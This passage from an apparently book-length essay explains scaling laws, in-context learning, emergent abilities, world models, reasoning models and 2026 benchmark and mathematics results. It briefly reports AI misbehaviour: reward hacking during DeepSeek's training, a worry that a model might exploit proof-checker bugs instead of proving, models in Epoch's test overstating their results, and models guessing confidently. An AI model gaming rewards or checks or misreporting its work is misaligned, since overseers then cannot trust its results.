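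GPT-3 runs 96 such operations side by side in every layer, each with its own tables. A layer whose vectors have length *m* contains about 12*m*² weights. GPT-3's vectors have length 12,288, so its 96 layers contain about 174 billion of its 175 billion weights.

The error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and 0.25 gives 1.39. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have an average error of 10.8. Training uses gradient descent to lower the average error over billions of tokens.

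### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this average depends on scale. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages. With *N* weights, *D* tokens and an amount of computing *C*, the error on new text closely followed

*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³/*N*)^0.076

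*L*(*D*) = (5.4 × 10¹³/*D*)^0.095

*L*(*C*) = (3.1 × 10⁸/*C*)^0.050

Each formula applies when the other quantities are not limiting the model's performance. *C* is measured in petaflop-days, and one petaflop-day is the number of operations a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The small exponents mean that the error falls steadily, but each reduction takes a large increase in scale. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the error by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. Halving the error by increasing computation alone would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

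The design of the network mattered surprisingly little, which fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson. The team could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and barely affect the error. Error on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with error on the kind of web pages used for training, so the gains carried over at least to other kinds of writing.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on making models larger. With ten times the computing, a model should be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and GPT-3 and several larger models trained on about 300 billion tokens each. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that the advice was wrong. Developers normally lower the learning rate during training. The 2020 study had used the same learning-rate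 schedule for every run and had measured some models' error partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short training look worse than it was and distorted the comparison between size and data.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because people do not write predictably. The second term is the cost of having a limited number of weights, and the third is the cost of having limited text. For 70 billion weights, the second term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.083. For 1.4 trillion tokens, the third is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.163. The predicted error is therefore 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

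With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, the predicted error is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so this 6% reduction takes a hundred times as much computing. The typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. But the part of the error above *E*, the only part that can be removed, falls by half.

By this analysis, a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow at the same rate. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over 7 percentage points better than Gopher. It scored higher than Gopher in anatomy (70% against 56%)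 but lower in college mathematics (32% against 37%), where random guessing would score 25%.

### Whether the laws still hold

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts and fitted the formula again. They found two faults in the original. The paper had rounded *β* too much, and the program that did the fitting had stopped too early. The change to the predictions looks small:

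| Fit | Weights | Tokens | *E* | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited text | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2022 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 2024 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 2024 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

The new fit supports the practical advice better than the original did, because it implies about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio used for Chinchilla, while the original constants implied about 70. It also changes the estimate of *E*, the minimum loss. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above *E* by the original fit but only 0.16 above it by the new one, so the two fits give quite different estimates of how much improvement is left, despite using nearly the same data.

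Later work mostly supports the advice but finds problems with the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that some published model sizes do not match the standard way of counting weights, but correcting them makes little difference. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the formula to only Hoffmann's smaller runs, and its predictions got noticeably worse for runs with 50 times as much computing. A more careful procedure can be much more accurate. As marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes, the Marin project used runs with 1/300 as much computing to forecast the error of a model with 25 billion weights, and published the forecast before training the model. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final error. The team kept the same recipe and mixture of text throughout,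 which probably helped a great deal.

Competing developers keep changing their recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text helped as much as a twelvefold increase in computing, and better models helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The constants in a scaling law therefore describe one recipe and one collection of text, and people can improve both. Many developers also deliberately ignore the 20-to-1 ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

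OpenAI's results are the best evidence about the largest models. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the errors of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the error as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These numbers can't be compared with Chinchilla's, because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. This is strong evidence against the wall that Marcus suspected in 2018. The results don't test the scaling laws, because they show the error by date, without the size of the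 models or the computing used to train them.

The supply of text is a more definite limit. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with 10 trillion weights should train on 292 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the usable public text written by people comes to about 300 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat text or generate more with other models, but the formula assumes fresh text throughout.

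### Learning from examples in the prompt

Lower error is of interest mainly because some tokens are hard to predict without a particular ability. Predicting the token after "48 + 76 =" depends on knowing how to add, and predicting the last word of a French translation depends on knowing French. Once a model has learned spelling and grammar, it can reduce its error further only by improving on cases like these.

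They are also too rare to change the average much. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The error on that token falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.0002. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a smooth curve might hide what look like qualitative changes.

Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented GPT-3 a few months later in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave it tasks by writing examples into the prompt, the text the model has to continue. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French equivalents and ends with another English word, a good continuation is the French for that word. In this process, known as in-context learning, the weights do not change, so the model picks up the task only through the activity that the examples produce in the network.

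With a set of solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all of its two-digit additions right, 80% of its three-digit ones and 9% of its five-digit ones. Without examples, it got 77% of the two-digit additions right. A search of the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49%, which is no better than guessing.

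In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found part of the mechanism behind in-context learning. In many transformers, some attention operations learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" appears again, they raise the probability of "Dalloway". Switching off these operations in small models removed most of the in-context learning, but the evidence in large models was only correlational. Copying alone also cannot explain how a model does addition.

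Lake and his colleagues had objected that programs need far more practice than people. GPT-3 was a partial counterexample, because it could learn some new tasks from a handful of examples, but only after training on roughly 200 billion words, vastly more than a child hears. The result still matters for the incremental argument because GPT-3, unlike the Atari program and AlphaZero, could translate, do arithmetic and answer trivia questions with a single set of weights, even though it was trained only to predict the next token.

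### Sudden abilities and smooth curves

The model one size below GPT-3, with 13 billion weights, got only about half of its two-digit sums right. Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, models of the GPT-3 type scored almost nothing across several sizes and then improved sharply at 13 billion weights, which nobody could have forecast from the smaller models' scores.

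Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring produces most of these jumps. If an answer has five tokens and the test gives a point only when all five are right, a model that gets each token right half the time will score 0.5⁵, or 3%. At 80% per token the score is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore produce a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They could also make an ability seem to appear suddenly in image networks by choosing a harsh enough rule. They allowed that some jumps might be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

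The Marin team's results fit this explanation, since its smaller models scored near chance on accuracy while the probabilities they gave to correct answers improved smoothly. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found a threshold that all-or-nothing scoring could not explain, because it appeared in the probability of the correct choice. On two multiple-choice exams, one of which was MMLU, that probability stayed flat until the model's prediction error dropped below a certain level, and then rose.

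Schaeffer and his co-authors were probably right about most of the published cases, but the jumps matter even where they were right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a plan with five necessary steps fails if any step does. The chances of getting each part right therefore multiply in useful work, as they do in the test scores that jump. For the incremental argument, this means that steady improvement in the parts can make a whole task possible quite quickly, and test scores may give little warning.

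### Parrots, an octopus and a board game

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave the best-known objection its name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper concerns other problems, such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in web text. The argument about meaning comes mainly from an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). They imagine a very clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders. The other islander is then attacked by a bear and asks how to build a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to have nothing useful to say, because it has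 never seen a stick or a bear.

Bender and Koller make two claims. The first is that words mean something only through their connection to things and intentions outside the text. No test of behaviour could settle this, so it matters less here. The second is a prediction that a system trained only on text will fail when it needs to reason about a new situation. In an appendix, they showed that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, replied to the bear attack with nonsense and could not complete "Three plus five equals", though language models could do such sums by the end of the year.

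However, better answers do not show how a model produces them. A model might still depend on what Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) call surface statistics, a long list of correlations with no model of the process behind the text. To test this in *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. The games consisted of random legal moves, and the transformer received only the names of the squares, such as "E3", as if they were the words of a sentence. They gave it no description of the board, the two colours or the rule for turning discs over.

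After training, the move the model rated most likely was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before. There are four possible opening moves, and to rule out memorising, the team trained another copy without the games that start with one particular opening. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

To look for the board inside the network, the researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the activity of the transformer's units. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained transformer. The information was therefore present, but the transformer might not have been using it.

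To find out, the team used gradient descent to change the activity until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and then let the transformer continue from there. Its predictions switched to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The change should have had little orderly effect if the transformer had been relying on correlations between move names. Across 1,000 positions, it predicted an average of 0.12 wrong moves, compared with 2.68 if it had kept its old predictions. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

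This is very good evidence that predicting a sequence can produce an internal model of whatever generates it. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the transformer's representation of the board is even simpler than it had seemed. The transformer records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Knowing this, they could edit its internal board by adding a vector.

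But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and the list of moves determines the whole position. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a less tidy case by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed possible turns, but the street map the team reconstructed from these predictions contained streets that do not exist and flyovers across other streets. When 1% of the streets were closed, the success rate of one model's routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%. So a model can predict very well with a badly wrong internal map, and the fault appears only when conditions change.

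Large language models seem to contain some of each. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers have found board positions inside models trained on chess games, and representations of space and time inside general language models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Texas came first and led to "Austin". When the team replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was combining two facts rather than recalling a stock phrase. For 36 + 59, one set of units estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one. The team could satisfactorily explain the model's behaviour on only about a quarter of the prompts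 it tried.

These findings rule out the strong form of the parrot argument, that prediction yields only surface statistics. They don't show that any particular answer comes from a sound model of the world, and the taxi experiment is a reason to check whether it does.

### What the error curve leaves open

A transformer can follow a scaling law without learning language or anything else that takes intelligence. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), small transformers predicted random walks around a random network of 8,000 points, and their errors fell along the same kind of curve. The curve describes how efficiently a program learns whatever its data contains, but does not show whether that includes general intelligence.

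The error also measures agreement with what people wrote, and people make mistakes. A perfect predictor continuing a weak student's exam paper would produce a weak student's answers. Such a model may be capable of better answers, and developers can often get them with further training, but the error curve does not show this ability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same prediction error, yet scored 127 and 149 on one scale of ability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The error is a better guide to ability among models trained only to predict. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), small models with the same error did about equally well on other tests, regardless of how they had reached it.

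A model's average score for predicting familiar kinds of text is least useful for judging how it will do on unfamiliar tasks, such as Chollet's ARC puzzles. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o, which predicted text far better and benefited from years of further work, solved about 5% in 2024.

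## Since 2024: Models trained to reason, and tests of how general they are

In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of a set of ARC puzzles that OpenAI had not seen. o3 is a reasoning model, a language model trained further by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released the first one, o1, that September without publishing its method. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

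### Rewarding the final answer

DeepSeek started with a language model that predicted text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic that a computer can mark. It supplied no worked solutions. For each problem, training went through four steps:

1. The model wrote 16 solutions. It picked each token at random, in line with its own probabilities, so the solutions differed.
2. A program rewarded each solution for a correct final answer and for keeping to a required layout. It did not mark the steps in between.
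3. The program compared each reward *r* with the others in the group, using *A* = (*r* − mean)/(standard deviation).
4. Gradient descent made solutions with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely.

Suppose all 16 solutions have the right layout and four have the right answer. The correct ones then get an *A* of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works only on problems the model can already solve occasionally, which is why developers first train it to predict text.

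A lucky solution could change the model too much, so DeepSeek limited each update. If *ρ* is a solution's new probability divided by its old one, training tries to raise the average of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*)

minus a small penalty for drifting away from a recent copy of the model. "Clip" means that a value of *ρ* outside the range counts as the nearest end of it. With *ε* = 0.2 and *A* = 1.73, raising *ρ* from 1 to 1.2 lifts this quantity from 1.73 to 2.08, and raising it further gains nothing.

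DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of training with 32 problems each, and the model produced about 5.3 million solutions, or about 16 for each problem. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. As training went on, the solutions grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. DeepSeek had not rewarded these habits directly, although the text the model first learned from must have contained many examples of them.

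This first version mixed English with Chinese and was poor at ordinary writing. For the model it released as R1, DeepSeek added readable worked solutions and alternated between training on examples and training by reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one of these stages used about 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own solutions.

A program cannot check whether an answer is helpful the way it can check a sum. DeepSeek therefore trained a second network to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers that a language model had compared, and used the scores as the reward. It used this reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training rounds, because longer training could teach the model to get high scores without giving better answers. This problem, known as reward hacking, makes training by reward much harder to use when a program cannot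 check the answers.

### What the extra training adds

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University questioned whether the reward teaches a model anything new. They compared models before and after this kind of training, giving each up to several hundred tries at a problem. The trained models did better with one try, but with many tries the original models caught up and often solved more of the problems. This suggests that training had mostly made the models reliable at solving problems they could already solve sometimes. A month later, a team at Nvidia reported that a model trained for longer on more varied tasks solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many tries it had.

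Greater reliability alone would matter a great deal in long tasks. Writing the steps down also increases what a transformer can compute. GPT-3 computes each token in 96 layers, but if it writes 1,000 tokens first, it can build on earlier results up to 1,000 times. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer allowed enough intermediate steps can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time (polynomial time). Transformers that answer at once almost certainly cannot solve all of these problems. The written text does the job of the tape that McCulloch and Pitts added to their network in 1943. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

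### Whether this is still pattern recognition

A reasoning model is still a network that learns from examples, although many of the examples are now its own attempts. It therefore does pattern recognition in the broad sense, and its successes support the incremental argument. People who call it "mere pattern matching" use the term more narrowly to mean that the model combines remembered solutions and has no method that would work on new cases.

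Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, defends a version of this view in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. He thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. The written steps would then work like mumbling to jog your memory, and the words would hardly matter as long as they brought up something useful. His laboratory replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and found that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University showed that rows of dots could sometimes replace the steps. Another team found that 30% to 60% of the steps in openly available models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

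Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would". He pointed to the published record of how an OpenAI model solved a research problem in May 2026. That record is a summary that two experts rewrote with another model's help, so it is poor evidence for his claim.

Kambhampati is right that the text a model writes is an unreliable account of how it gets its answer. This is unsurprising, since DeepSeek's reward depended on the answer and the layout, and did not penalise useless or misleading steps. But a network can follow a sound method that its text does not describe, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. Changing the problem is a better test of whether the method is sound, because a remembered solution should then stop working.

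### Kiwis and towers

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced a test called GSM-Symbolic in October 2024. They took 100 school arithmetic questions from a popular test and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tried did worse on the new versions than on the originals, especially when the numbers changed, although GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

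The team also added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one, reprinted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered scores by up to 65 percentage points. GPT-4o lost 32 points and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5.

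Showing the models solved examples with similar distractions did little to help, which suggests a weakness in the method itself. This counts against the explanation that a model might take the remark as a hint because school problems rarely mention a number for no reason, a mistake schoolchildren can also make. The smaller drop in o1-preview's score suggests that training by reward reduces the weakness without removing it.

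Another Apple team, led by Parshin Shojaee, tested reasoning models more directly in *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. The team used four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. Ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less. Giving them the solution method made almost no difference.

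Critics soon found faults in the test. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the full list of moves for a large tower could exceed the models' output limit. One critic, Alex Lawsen, asked models for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, and they wrote it correctly. But in the original test, the models already failed often at eight discs, whose 255 moves fitted within the limit.

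A model can collapse like this even if it has a method. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will finish eight discs in 77% of attempts and ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, in 36%. At 99% per move, it will finish eight discs in 8% of attempts and ten discs almost never. Supplying the method did not help, which also points to mistakes in carrying it out. In November 2025 a team led by the company Cognizant solved the puzzle for 20 discs, more than a million moves, without an error. The team asked a small language model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers.

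Bubeck says that the Apple results came from a quirk in how developers trained older models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Kambhampati accepts that newer models can follow more steps than older ones, though unevenly. The 2025 results therefore described the models of the time fairly but did not establish a permanent limit.

### Puzzles made to resist practice

Companies can train a model, on purpose or by accident, on the questions that will later test it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, became a standard measure, and leading models reached about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that a strong model had often failed. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce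 some of the official solutions from memory.

Chollet kept some of his ARC puzzles private to avoid this, and he and his colleagues have twice replaced the test with a harder one:

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 (early version) | 76%, or 88% with far more computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | o3 | about 3% |
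| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best language models at launch | under 1% |

OpenAI had trained the early version of o3 on about 300 public ARC puzzles, so its training covered the format but not the test puzzles. Chollet's 2019 prediction was right about the methods of the time, since larger models trained only to predict text made little progress. Most of the improvement came from training by reward, which is still a form of the pattern recognition he doubted.

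o3's drop from 76% on the first version to 3% on the second shows that it had not acquired whatever people use to solve both. But the score on the second version then rose to 85% in under a year, so a low score on a new test does not reliably indicate a lasting limit. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games without instructions. The player has to discover both the goal and the rules, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with how many a person takes. This scoring is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

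A high score also does not show how a model solved the puzzles. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and her colleagues asked models to state the rule they had used in a collection of simpler puzzles of this kind. The models often reached the right answer through what the team called "surface-level 'shortcuts'", whereas people described the intended idea. Mitchell compares this to a network that learned to identify skin cancer partly from the rulers in the photographs. Doctors more often measure dangerous growths, so the shortcut worked on those photographs but would fail on ones without a ruler.

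### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem is a much better test of whether a model can go beyond remembered solutions. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and cleverer spacing gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only barely faster than *n*, eventually staying below *n* raised to any fixed power greater than 1. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved the conjecture in a single attempt.

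The results quickly became more important. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Problems. In October it released hundreds of further results at once. The same month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Human experts had already worked through the proof.

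The full Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the line with real part ½ (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). For large enough *s*, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. If true, the hypothesis limits how far the standard estimate of the number of primes up to a given number can be from the true count. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. The hypothesis would guarantee that the error there is less than about 1.1 million, and that it never grows much faster than the square root of the given number.

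On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to prove the hypothesis but obtained only a lesser result as a by-product. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search this time, steering it from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence about what a strong mathematician and a model can do together, and the unit distance result is better evidence about what a model can do alone.

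Few people expected it so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for a proof with AI's help. Skilled forecasters had put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium Problem by the end of the year at 10%. Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

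If "retrieval" means finding an existing solution, it cannot explain these results, because no solution existed. A weaker version, that the model combines known techniques in new ways, could still be true, but it would also describe much of human mathematics. Nobody can yet tell how original the Riemann proof is. Alpöge has published no ordinary paper, and *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long.

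### What a machine check establishes

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. It is a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as one that has been checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel does the checking. It rejects any step that does not follow, no matter who wrote the proof or how they thought of it.

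But a valid proof may prove the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers if *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so this version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October, OpenAI released roughly 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did.

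For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers ruled out these problems within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard library. Dozens of people ran the code without errors, and two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked every step, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that he had just built one of those two because AI had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that it might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof.

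Machine checking lets people trust a proof that is far too long to read, and it can supply a reward that is much harder to cheat than another network's assessment. It also removes much of Mitchell's worry about right answers for wrong reasons, because in a proof the reasons are part of the answer. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight and understanding, and that these proofs do not. Their objection matters much more for the purpose of mathematics than for what the machine can do.

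### Work that is harder to check

Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI tested a task between these extremes. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they had already seen the method.

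A computer can score a training method, so a lack of automatic checks does not explain the failure. But each score requires training a network, which takes time and money, and the result depends partly on chance. A model could test many possible steps in a proof with the time and money needed for one such experiment. A model working on training methods therefore has to choose its experiments well, and reinforcement learning on school mathematics gives little practice at that.

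In November Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary tests. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so they could not have reliably checked their own results. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models were clearly useful across quite different jobs, but they fell short in judgement, which is also the hardest thing to mark automatically.

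Models also still guess when they do not know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. In late 2026 the figure was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that the usual scoring encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so declining is better. The wide range between models suggests that confident guessing depends heavily on how developers train them and is not inherent in the approach.

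Learning after training may be a deeper problem. A system that depends on its developers for all lasting learning still lacks part of general intelligence. Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it. A user can put notes and examples into the prompt, but the model does not get better at a job over months as an employee does. Training it further on new material alone can damage what it learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a network that learned to add one to a number, then lost most of those sums as it learned to add two. Developers avoid the worst of this by mixing old material with new, but doing so for every user is expensive.

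### Who expects what, and why

The most confident forecasts come from people who think AI will soon speed up its own development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would do all the work of software developers within a year and Nobel-level research in several fields within two (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He argued that models that write code and assist with research will help build better ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been more doubtful, putting superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November 2026 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind, largely because of how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in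 every field by 2030.

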